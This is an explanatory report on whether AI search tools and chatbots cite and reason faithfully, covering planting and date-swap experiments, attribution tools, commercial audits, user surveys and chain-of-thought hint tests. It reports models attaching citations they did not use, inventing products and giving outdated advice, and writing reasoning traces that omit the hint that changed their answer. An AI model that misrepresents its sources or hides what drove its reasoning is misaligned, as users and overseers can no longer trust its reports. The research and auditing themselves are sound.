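Citation precision of a passage c = 1 if s has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

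A cited passage is irrelevant if it does not support the sentence on its own and the other cited passages support the sentence without it. ALCE averages recall over all the sentences in an answer and precision over all the citations.

Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot about ibuprofen and gets this invented answer, in which the letters stand for linked pages:

| Sentence | Cited pages | Recall | Precision |
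|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. | A, a leaflet with this warning | 1 | A: 1 |
| Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, and warfarin slows clotting. | B, which covers the first half; C, which covers the second | 1 | B: 1, C: 1 |
| Paracetamol is usually a safer painkiller for people on warfarin. | D, which gives this advice; E, on fever in children | 1 | D: 1, E: 0 |
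| A single ibuprofen tablet is harmless. | A, which contains nothing of the kind | 0 | A: 0 |

Three of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 75%. Four of the six citations count as precise, so citation precision is 67%. B and C both count because the second sentence would lose its full support if either were removed. The dangerous sentence lowers the scores no more than a harmless unsupported one would. If the leaflet were wrong, a sentence that repeated its mistake would still get full marks, so ALCE scores the accuracy of answers separately.

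The automatic judge agreed with human judges about 85% of the time on recall and 78% on precision. It did worse on precision partly because it can't detect partial support. Later benchmarks use general language models as judges or break each sentence into separate claims, according to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025).

On questions that needed longer explanations, the best models of 2023 left about half of their output without full support from citations, and audits of commercial search products found similar problems. Newer models do much better. In Tian and colleagues' simulated search engine, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 96% on citation recall and 89% on precision.

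### How a correct citation can be unfaithful

The first sentence about warfarin gets full marks on both scores. But the interaction with ibuprofen is widely documented, so a model has probably learned it in training. It may have produced the warning from memory and then cited page A because the words matched, which would make the citation correct but unfaithful.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They define a citation as faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement.

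The difference hardly matters to a patient who opens page A, because the page contains the correct warning. It matters more when the manufacturer has just revised the leaflet, because a model that answers from memory may then give the old advice above a link to the new version.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

Adding irrelevant text to the model's input should not change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents and cite them. They gave it real questions from the Natural Questions collection, each with five Wikipedia passages.

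After the model had answered a question, such as which penguin is the biggest, the researchers took a short phrase it had attached a citation to, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. They then asked the question again with the altered passage in the input. Adding the phrase doesn't make the passage evidence for the answer, so if the model now cites it, the likely reason is that the words match.

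Command R+ cited the doctored passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document. The rate was 57% when the model had classified the passage as relevant but had not cited it, and 55% when it had cited the passage for something else.

The well-known figure of "up to 57%" is therefore a share of test cases in which the researchers had doctored a relevant but uncited passage. They built 702 such cases but appear to have counted only those in which the new answer repeated the original phrase, which were 63% to 70% of cases across the three groups. The figure is not the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers, although the paper's abstract words it that way. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) applies it to citations in "current attributed RAG systems", although Wallat and colleagues tested a single model.

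The experiment also does not establish where the answer came from. Command R+ might have taken the right answer from a genuine source and then chosen its citation by matching words. In that case, the answer would not have come from memory, but the citation would still be a poor guide to the model's source.

### A reproduction with a control

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, September 2026) uses a stricter version of the test to examine whether training a model to search for answers also makes its citations more faithful. It compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, with three search agents that other teams built from it by reinforcement learning. The reward in this training depends mainly on whether the agent's final answer is right, and not on whether the agent cites the passage it used.

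Each model answered about 500 questions from each of four collections, using the same five passages and ending every sentence with exactly one citation. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the model's answer into a passage that the model had not cited for that sentence. In one case, the base model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still in its input.

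They also added a control that Wallat and colleagues had lacked, which was to measure how often the model cites the passage when nobody has planted anything in it:

Attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

For a retrieved but uncited passage, the second term is zero, because removing the planted words restores the original input and the model repeats its original answer. For a passage that the model already cites elsewhere in its answer, the second term is 100% if any citation of the passage counts. The raw rates for such passages ran from 79% to 90%, but after subtraction they became negative. Khan and Bhuyan therefore based their main results on uncited passages and counted a citation only if it was attached to the matching sentence. The table gives the attributable rates in per cent:

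| Question collection | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents did detectably better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3 percentage points worse. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, so a large improvement is unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a small one.

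Khan and Bhuyan summarise the base model's results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. Like the 57%, this is the share of citations that moved when someone planted words, so it does not measure the rate in ordinary conversations, where nobody does that.

Khan and Bhuyan's rates are much lower than those for Command R+, partly because they included cases in which the original words did not reappear in the new answer. Those words reappear in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody plants them, so leaving out the other cases would raise the 14% rate on Natural Questions to perhaps 23% at most. The rest of the gap could come from differences in the model, the citation format or the choice of words to plant.

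The authors state several limits:

- The agents normally run their own searches, but here they had to answer from five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer up to 52% of the questions in a collection, possibly because it would otherwise have searched again.
- The agents differ from the base model in having had any extra training at all, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.
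- Search-R1's developers had trained it on questions from Natural Questions.
- The planted words always came at the end of a passage, where their position might have affected the result.
- After planting, the doctored passage really does contain the words of the answer. A model that cites it may simply be obeying the instruction to answer from the passages, and nobody checked by hand how often this reading fits.

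The last point affects the planting test as a whole. The Heath Ledger citation is plainly bad, but planting a fuller phrase could turn a passage into a source that a careful person might also cite.

Website owners have a commercial reason to exploit this sensitivity to wording. Tian and colleagues built software that makes small edits to a page until an AI search engine cites it. After the edits, their simulated engine cited the page for 80% of questions, up from 57%. In a smaller trial with ChatGPT's web search, the share rose from 39% to 48%. Some of the edits added missing information or repaired broken pages, so the extra citations may be faithful. But whether an engine cites a page depends partly on how well its owner has tuned it.

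### Changing a fact in every passage

Another test changes the fact on which the answer depends, whereas the planting test changes text that should not matter. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false one in every passage and asked the question again. For example, if the passages say that US regulators approved warfarin in 1954, the researchers might change the year to 1979. A model that then answers "1979" has used the passages, while one that still answers "1954" has relied on memory.

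In clear cases, the six open models tested relied on memory between 1.2% and 15.7% of the time, with Llama-3.1-8B at the top of that range. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for one with 14 billion parameters. The four larger models attached a citation to at least 89% of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as when they used the passages.

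These rates depend on how far the false date is from the true one. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the date was off by 2 to 5 years, but 16.3% of the time when it was off by 120 to 200 years. A person who knew the subject would distrust a source with a date that far wrong, so some of what the test counts as unfaithfulness may be reasonable. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave a more useful answer that included both the date in the passage and the date it had learned, and noted that the source seemed to be wrong.

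An early version of the experiment changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to have remembered it. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. The method still covers only answers that contain a number.

Abbas and colleagues also ran an automatic support check of the kind ALCE uses, and it did no better than chance at distinguishing answers from memory from answers based on the passages. They argue that such checks are bound to fail because a model that answers from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer. That is true of ordinary use, where the memory and the source usually match, but it does not explain this result, because the researchers had removed the remembered date from every passage. The checker failed to detect a plain contradiction between the answer and the passage, which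 is a weakness of the checker and a warning for anyone who relies on one to verify dates or doses.

### Removing parts of the supplied text

Planting and swapping show how a model reacts to doctored input. To test an ordinary answer, a developer can instead delete parts of the supplied text and see how the answer's probability changes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) turned this method into a general tool. It looks for the sources that caused the model to produce a statement, which may differ from the sources that support it. If a model misreads a sentence in a leaflet, a search for support finds nothing, but ContextCite should point to the misread sentence.

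The tool splits the supplied text into d sentences and deletes a random selection of them many times over. Each time, it keeps the original answer fixed and computes the probability that the model would give it. Let vᵢ be 1 if sentence i stays and 0 if the tool deletes it, and let f(v) be the resulting probability. The tool then fits a weighted sum:

log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

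The weight wᵢ is the influence of sentence i. The logarithm converts a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value and so suits a weighted sum. The approach resembles LIME but uses sentences instead of facts about a loan applicant.

Deleting several sentences at once matters when sources repeat each other. Suppose two pages both contain the warning about ibuprofen. The model has a 97% chance of giving the warning if it sees either page and a 10% chance if it sees neither. Deleting one page at a time changes nothing, so both pages look irrelevant. The log-odds are 3.48 with at least one page and −2.20 with neither, and the best-fitting sum gives each page a weight of about 2.8.

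Usually only a few sentences in a text matter for any one statement, so ContextCite uses lasso to set the weights of unimportant sentences to zero. Without this, a long text could need a huge number of deletions. In one example, 32 rounds of deletion were enough for a text of 98 sentences. In tests on two small models, deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest generally lowered the answer's probability at least as much as deleting those picked by other methods. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the text and the model followed it, ContextCite ranked the instruction first more than 95% of the time.

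ContextCite is less informative when the model can answer from memory. If the model has a 95% chance of giving the warning without either page, both weights fall to about 0.3. Cohen-Wang and colleagues would take such low weights as a sign that the answer came from memory. But when Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it could not distinguish between answers from memory and answers based on the passages. Given one answer of each type, it ranked them correctly about 51% of the time, no better than chance.

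Another of their results helps explain this. The model could have produced 220 of the answers without any documents, yet it followed the altered passage in 191 of these cases. Deleting a passage hardly changes the answer when the model can produce it from memory. But if the passage is altered so that it conflicts with the model's memory, the model usually follows the passage. A low weight therefore shows that the model did not need the page, but not that it ignored the page.

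Consumers can't run such tests on most products because the companies behind the leading closed models don't release the probabilities. Researchers have also begun to study the model components that produce citations, as in *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026).

### Tracing an answer to the training data

An answer from memory also has sources, namely the documents on which developers trained the model. An influence function estimates how much the probability of an answer would change if developers removed one training example and trained the model again. Retraining a large model once for every document is impossible, so the method uses an approximation:

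Influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example and z′ is the answer. L is the loss, which is low when the model gives a text high probability, and ∇L is how the loss would change with a small change in each of the model's weights. H is how the slope of the overall training loss changes as the weights change. The score is high when changes to the weights that would make the training example more probable would also make the answer more probable.

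*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled the method up to models with as many as 52 billion parameters and found that an example's influence fell almost to zero when the order of its key phrases was reversed. The formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change in the weights would lower the loss, which is rarely true of language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings tested. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of changing the training data.

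Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence scores by training models with and without the sentences that contained particular facts or grammatical patterns. For the cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they checked whether the scores picked out the removed sentences. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained it. For facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, the best method reached only 26%. With another leading method, two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned just one half of the fact, such as Paris but not France. Such sentences may well have helped the model learn, but a user would learn little from them about where an answer came from. The models were small, and each had only one training run.

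*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method that works in seconds. It was built for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, which for one model contained 4.6 trillion tokens. It keeps the stretches made up of the rarest words, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by how closely they match the conversation. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool showed training documents containing the same words. A user can often follow a link to the original web page and judge whether to believe it.

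Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat the matching documents as causes of the answer, evidence for it or citations. The model may have learned the same fact from thousands of other pages that word it differently, so a single statement may matter little. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by retraining a model after removing every sentence they could find that named both halves of a fact, along with many that named only one. Accuracy on 3,221 well-documented facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filter probably missed some mentions, and the model could sometimes guess, but it was nearly as accurate without most of the sentences that a matching tool would have displayed.

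A tool that looks for exact wording can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables often kept OLMoTrace from ranking the true source of longer code snippets first, because each new name broke up the matching text. Such a tool can also match ordinary phrases to pages that didn't influence the answer. For example, "in the central terminal near gate C2" might match pages about several airports without any of them having led the model to send a traveller to the wrong gate.

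## Audits of deployed AI search and surveys of its users

Researchers can plant words or swap dates only when they control what a model reads, and they rarely have that control with a commercial product. In an audit, they test the product as customers get it. They ask it realistic questions, record the answers and links, and have people or another model grade them. This gives a failure rate for those questions at that time.

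An audit can't easily show why a product failed. If a chatbot gives the wrong airport gate but links to a directory that lists the right one, the model may have ignored the directory, or someone may have corrected the directory since. The auditor also can't tell whether any traveller went to the wrong gate. For similar reasons, most audits measure citation correctness but not citation faithfulness.

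### The first audits

In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang of Stanford University published an early and influential audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Human judges checked answers from four products, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence beside them. Sentences without a citation counted as unsupported, so the 51.5% figure reflects both missing and inadequate citations.

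For Consumers International's *The Consumer Experience of Generative AI* (2024), 33 consumer advocates in 19 countries put set questions to three chatbots that could retrieve documents. Only 46% to 56% of the answers had citations, depending on the question. The organisation warned that the exercise was neither a representative sample nor a controlled trial. In two much larger audits from 2026, more than 90% of answers came with links, so the main concern is now the quality of links rather than their absence.

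### Three ways a real source can mislead

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, online forums on subjects such as medicine, law, programming and personal finance. They chose communities where a good answer takes expertise, companies have something to sell, and a bad answer could affect someone's safety or money. They downloaded the cited pages and had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, mark 761,495 citations from 1 to 5 on three measures, counting a 1 or 2 as a failure.

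- **Fidelity** is whether the page contains what the answer attributes to it, which is citation correctness under another name. 30.6% of citations failed.
- **Suitability** is whether that type of source is credible enough for the subject. A personal blog may do for a cooking question but not for a medical one. 27.1% failed.
- **Alignment** is whether the page's purpose fits what the user wants. A sales page cited for a factual question fails. 5.1% failed.

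Only 0.42% of citations failed on all three measures. Seo and colleagues note that this is the rate expected by chance (0.306 × 0.271 × 0.051 ≈ 0.0042) and conclude that the failures are independent. Their other figures suggest that the failures are not quite independent. 22.2% of citations failed on fidelity alone, 19.8% on suitability alone and 2.2% on alignment alone, which implies that about 6.6% failed on both fidelity and suitability, compared with the 8.3% expected by chance. The figures also imply that about 53% of citations failed on at least one measure, and that checking fidelity alone would have missed more than two-fifths of those.

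Models that did well on one measure often did badly on another. Claude Haiku had the lowest rate of fidelity failures, 12.3%, but 30.1% of its citations were to unsuitable sources. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, but 42.3% failed on fidelity. Suitability failures were nearly twice as common in subjects such as health and finance, where Seo and colleagues set a higher standard for sources.

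A user can't see these differences in the text of an answer. When Seo and colleagues asked ten models about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and all their citations passed the fidelity check. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations failed the check.

Citation quality varied more between companies than between models from the same company. Seo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the search system behind each company's models. That is plausible, but ten models from five companies are too few to separate the effect of the search system from other differences, such as how each company trains its models to cite. A comparison of two Perplexity models gives their explanation some support. The reasoning model had a fidelity failure rate of 18.0%, compared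 with 34.1% for the ordinary model, but their rates of unsuitable sources differed by less than 2 percentage points. This suggests that reasoning may help a model use the pages it finds properly, but may not help it find better ones.

GPT-4o mini's marks agreed well with those of human judges on samples of 200 citations per measure. The researchers could not download the pages behind 37% of the citations, largely because forums block automated visitors, so they regard their failure rates as lower bounds. That is reasonable for suitability, but the failure rate for fidelity could be too high, because a properly supported sentence would look invented if the page had changed or the software had captured only part of its text.

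### What a failure rate means for an answer with ten claims

Users read whole answers, so the rate per citation understates how often they meet an unsupported claim. Suppose an answer makes ten claims with one citation each, and each claim has a probability p of lacking support, regardless of the others. Then:

Chance of at least one unsupported claim = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

| Share of claims without support | Average number in ten | Chance of at least one |
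|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 13.1% (Claude Sonnet's fidelity failures) | 1.3 | 75% |
| 30.6% (all ten models' fidelity failures) | 3.1 | 97% |
| 48.5% (the 2023 audit) | 4.9 | 99.9% |

The share of unsupported claims would have to fall below 6.7% before most ten-claim answers were free of them.

But errors in the same answer are not independent, because the claims share a question, a search and often a page. If the search returns an old page about capital gains tax, every claim that the model takes from it may be wrong for the same reason. For a given error rate, this clustering doesn't change the average number of unsupported claims per answer, but it means that fewer answers contain any. In the extreme case, where an answer's ten claims are either all supported or all unsupported, a 13.1% rate would mean that 13.1% of answers contained only unsupported claims and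 the rest contained none.

In a more realistic, intermediate case, half of all questions are easy, with 3% of claims unsupported, and half are hard, with 23.2% unsupported. The average is still 13.1%, but about 60% of ten-claim answers would contain at least one unsupported claim, instead of 75%.

The figures for Claude Sonnet show a similar gap. It gave an average of 12.7 citations per answer, so if errors were independent, about 83% of its answers would contain at least one fidelity failure. Seo and colleagues found that 62.9% did. The difference is probably due in part to failures clustering in the same answers, but variation in the number of citations and pages that could not be downloaded may also contribute. The share of answers with a failure on at least one of the three measures ranged from 71.3% for Claude Haiku to 96.1% for a reasoning version of xAI's Grok. The 96.1% is a share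 of test answers, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of users.

If errors bunch, a user who finds one bad link also has reason to distrust the rest of the answer, whereas if errors were independent, checking one link would tell the user nothing about the other nine.

### Cited pages that a language model wrote

A user who opens a link to check a chatbot's answer may find text that another language model wrote. In *Synthetic Sources*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) looked for such pages among the sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cite. They collected 712 questions that people had asked AI systems about politics, health and the environment, and used software to type them into each product's ordinary website.

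The 2,848 answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. The detection tool Pangram classified about 16% of these as AI-generated. The rate was highest for Copilot, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%.

The true share of AI-generated pages may be higher. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text, it did not flag 31% of them. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%. This is only a rough correction, because nobody had confirmed that all 105 articles were AI-generated.

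The audit did not check the facts on any page, and an AI-generated page can be accurate. But it may also contain hallucinations, in which case its agreement with the chatbot could falsely reassure the user. A site's reputation often won't help users judge a page either, because about 97% of the AI-generated pages came from outside the 25 most-cited sites, and most sites outside that group received only one or two citations.

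### From retrieved pages to cited ones

These audits cover the pages a product cites but not those it finds and leaves out. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, observed part of this selection using data about searches and results that ChatGPT's website sends to the user's browser. Between March and July 2026, they asked ChatGPT 40 questions in English and 40 in Chinese, 20 times each.

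With GPT-5.5 in "Instant" mode, ChatGPT typically rewrote the question as one or two searches and found about 23 main candidate pages. It cited about 6.5 pages, including some grouped under another reference and not shown separately. GPT-5.4 in "Thinking" mode, which the researchers tested on fewer questions, ran about 12 searches and found about 74 candidates but cited only about 8 pages.

The model was more likely to cite pages that kept appearing when the researchers repeated a question, and pages for which the search had returned a long extract. About 17% of the cited extracts had at least 500 characters, compared with 2% of the uncited ones. A long extract may give the model more information to use, but length is not a sign of accuracy, which the study did not measure. The study also could not show which pages influenced an answer, since the model may have used some that it did not cite.

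The results varied widely between attempts. Over 20 attempts at the same question, GPT-5.5 found an average of 132 different pages, and about 45% of them appeared only once. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get different links, and auditors who ask each question once see only one of many possible answers.

Audit results also depend on how auditors access a product. Jiang and colleagues put the same questions to similar models through OpenAI's programming interface (API) and to Google Search. Together, the two sources returned only about a quarter of the pages that ChatGPT's website had cited. *Verified Misguidance* used APIs, so its figures for GPT-5 may not match what people saw in ChatGPT, which has since moved to newer models.

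Repeating questions over time can reveal errors that come and go. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026 for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, or presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

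### Tests of money and legal questions

The consumer group Which? has had its own experts mark chatbots' answers. In its latest round, in 2026, it asked the free versions of five chatbots 15 common questions about personal finance. The experts scored each answer out of 20 on each of five qualities, including accuracy, clarity and ethical responsibility. The previous round, in September 2025, had 40 questions that also covered law, health and travel, and it used slightly different criteria.

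| Product | Overall score, September 2025 | Overall score, 2026 (money only) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% |
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested |

The 2026 accuracy scores ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. These are average marks, not the percentage of answers that were right.

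The individual errors are more informative than the scores. ChatGPT named a product that did not exist when asked for the best savings rates, and sent someone looking for a lost pension to an advice service that had closed. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. The tools also cited some weak sources, including a Reddit discussion about council tax (ChatGPT) and an enthusiast's YouTube video promoting shares (AI Overviews).

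Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, which is a fair criticism of the ranking. Each question counts for almost 7 percentage points of a product's accuracy score, so one or two badly answered questions could account for the whole gap between Gemini and ChatGPT. Perplexity's fall from first place to joint last may also be due more to the choice of questions than to any change in the product. The small sample does not account for the invented savings product. OpenAI replied that it got different results in its own tests with search switched on, and that ChatGPT's links let users check information.

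The legal questions come from the September 2025 round, when Which? reviewed 228 answers. When researchers asked about slow broadband, AI Overviews and Meta AI gave the wrong answer that customers could leave any contract without a penalty. That right depends on whether the provider has joined a voluntary code. Gemini's advice to withhold money from a builder who had done a bad job could put the customer in breach of contract. Copilot gave the misleading answer that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed.

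The researchers also put a deliberate mistake in one question, which asked how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance. The allowance for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. Neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected the mistake, and both gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules. In another answer, Copilot listed Which? as a source but gave advice from elsewhere.

### Tests of news questions

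The largest international test of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The German international broadcaster DW (2025) reports that the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer.

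Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 45% of the AI assistants' answers about news had a significant problem of some kind and 31% had a significant sourcing problem. *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, a post on the research blog beSpacific, adds that 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. The post's headline puts the rate of misrepresentation at 45%, but that figure includes answers whose only fault may have been a missing or wrong source.

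Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the average for the other three was about 35%. More than half of the answers in the BBC's first study, in February 2025, had significant problems. The EBU and BBC report some improvement since then but caution against comparing the two studies directly, because the first involved a single broadcaster. These organisations also have an interest in the result, as the EBU is pressing regulators to enforce the law against AI companies.

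A newer test gives a similar error rate for elections. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, put 3,136 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and had experts judge the answers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI's own announcement, *Introducing NewsBench*, leads with a 90% failure rate. That figure also counts answers with a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet, so it depends heavily on what the company treats as a flaw.

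None of these failure rates shows whether people would do better without a chatbot, because that requires comparing chatbots with an alternative. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, made such a comparison. They put 30 questions based on false stories to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Every chatbot caught the falsehood in a question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled.

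*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and were less likely than the search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Many people see these summaries without choosing to use a chatbot, so the chatbot results may not apply to them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much people learned when they researched political issues with either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. AISI found that knowledge of the issues rose by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. An assistant can thus have a high failure rate in an audit and still leave its users better informed than they were. But the experiment covered four political issues, and a person who acts on one wrong tax rate can lose money even if they have learned a lot else.

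### What users believe about accuracy and sources

In the 2023 survey that the Competition and Markets Authority cited, 43% of UK users of generative AI thought it always produced factually correct output. Later surveys used different questions, so they can't show whether this misconception has become less common.

The polling company Yonder surveyed 4,189 UK adults for Which? in September 2025. About half said they used AI to search the web. Of these, 47% trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did 65% of frequent users. As in the 2023 survey, it is unclear whether use led to trust or trust led to use. A third of all respondents believed that AI draws on authoritative sources. In *Verified Misguidance*, official institutions and research accounted for only 26% of citations, while blogs, social media and company sites accounted for 50%.

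Of the respondents, 19% said they always or often relied on AI for medical advice, 17% for financial advice and 12% for legal advice. The share of people who get news from chatbots rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's annual survey. In *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, Ponsford (2026) reports a figure about twice as high from a survey by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Such estimates depend on the country and the wording of the question.

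OpenAI's reply to Which? relied on users opening the links. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they do. In Consumers International's 2024 exercise, 85% of the advocates said they would always check a chatbot's output further, but they were consumer professionals who had just been looking for errors, and they were describing their intentions.

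British regulators are still gathering evidence. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the Competition and Markets Authority, Ofcom and the regulators for data protection and financial services. Its *Call for Input* (2026), published in June, asks how well consumers understand AI, how far they engage with companies' disclosures, and what would give them good reason to trust a system. It contains no survey results, but it observes that making individual consumers solely responsible for managing the risks may not work well, because they may lack the interest or understanding this requires.

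Surveys are a good way to find out what people believe and how common a misconception is. They are less reliable on behaviour, because people misremember what they did and may claim to be more careful than they are. A person who says they click on links may do so once a month and look only at the name of the site. Surveys also cannot show that trust is misplaced, because "reasonable" trust may suit someone who asks a chatbot for recipes but not someone who asks it for tax rates. To find out, researchers would need to know which answers each person received, which ones they checked and what they did next.

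## Testing chain of thought by changing the question

Users can open a page that a chatbot cites, but they have no comparable way to check whether a reasoning trace shows what led the model to its answer. For example, a shopper who reads in a trace that buyers have 14 days to return something can look up the law, but not whether the model relied on that rule. Researchers test this indirectly by changing one thing in the question, seeing whether the answer changes, and then searching the trace for any mention of the change.

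The most common version is the hint test. Suppose a researcher asks a model how long a UK shopper has to return a faulty kettle for a full refund, and offers four options: 14 days, 28 days, 30 days or six months. The model correctly answers 30 days. The researcher asks again, adding "I'm fairly sure it's 14 days", and the model now answers 14 days. In its trace, the model justifies this with the rule that gives online shoppers 14 days to cancel an order. That rule exists, but it covers purchases people have changed their minds about, and the model did not apply it the first time. The only difference between the two questions was the researcher's guess, which does not appear in the trace.

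The full test repeats this over many questions:

1. Ask each question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint towards an option the model did not choose.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Count how many traces in those cases mention the hint.

One changed answer is weak evidence that the hint had an effect, because models often answer the same question differently on two attempts. But if hundreds of answers change to the hinted option and few change to any other, the hint must have caused most of the changes.

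The approach goes back to a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, which the Competition and Markets Authority cites in a footnote. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these features changed the models' answers on a range of reasoning tasks, and that the written explanations did not mention them. Turpin and colleagues also asked questions about two people that the text did not give enough information to answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reports that models sometimes relied on social stereotypes without mentioning them.

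### Six kinds of hint

Those models wrote out their steps because a prompt told them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that developers had trained to reason at length. They used multiple-choice questions from the standard collections MMLU (57 academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Later papers reuse the six kinds of hint they added to these questions. The table draws on the definitions in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) and the wording in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026).

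| Kind of hint | How it points to option C |
|---|---|
| Opinion | "A Stanford professor really thinks that the answer is C" |
| Consistency | The conversation shows that the model has already answered C |
| Visual pattern | A black square stands next to C |
| Metadata | Machine-readable tags on the question give C as the answer |
| Grader | A piece of marking code accepts only C |
| Unauthorised information | The prompt announces a break-in to the system and gives C as the answer |

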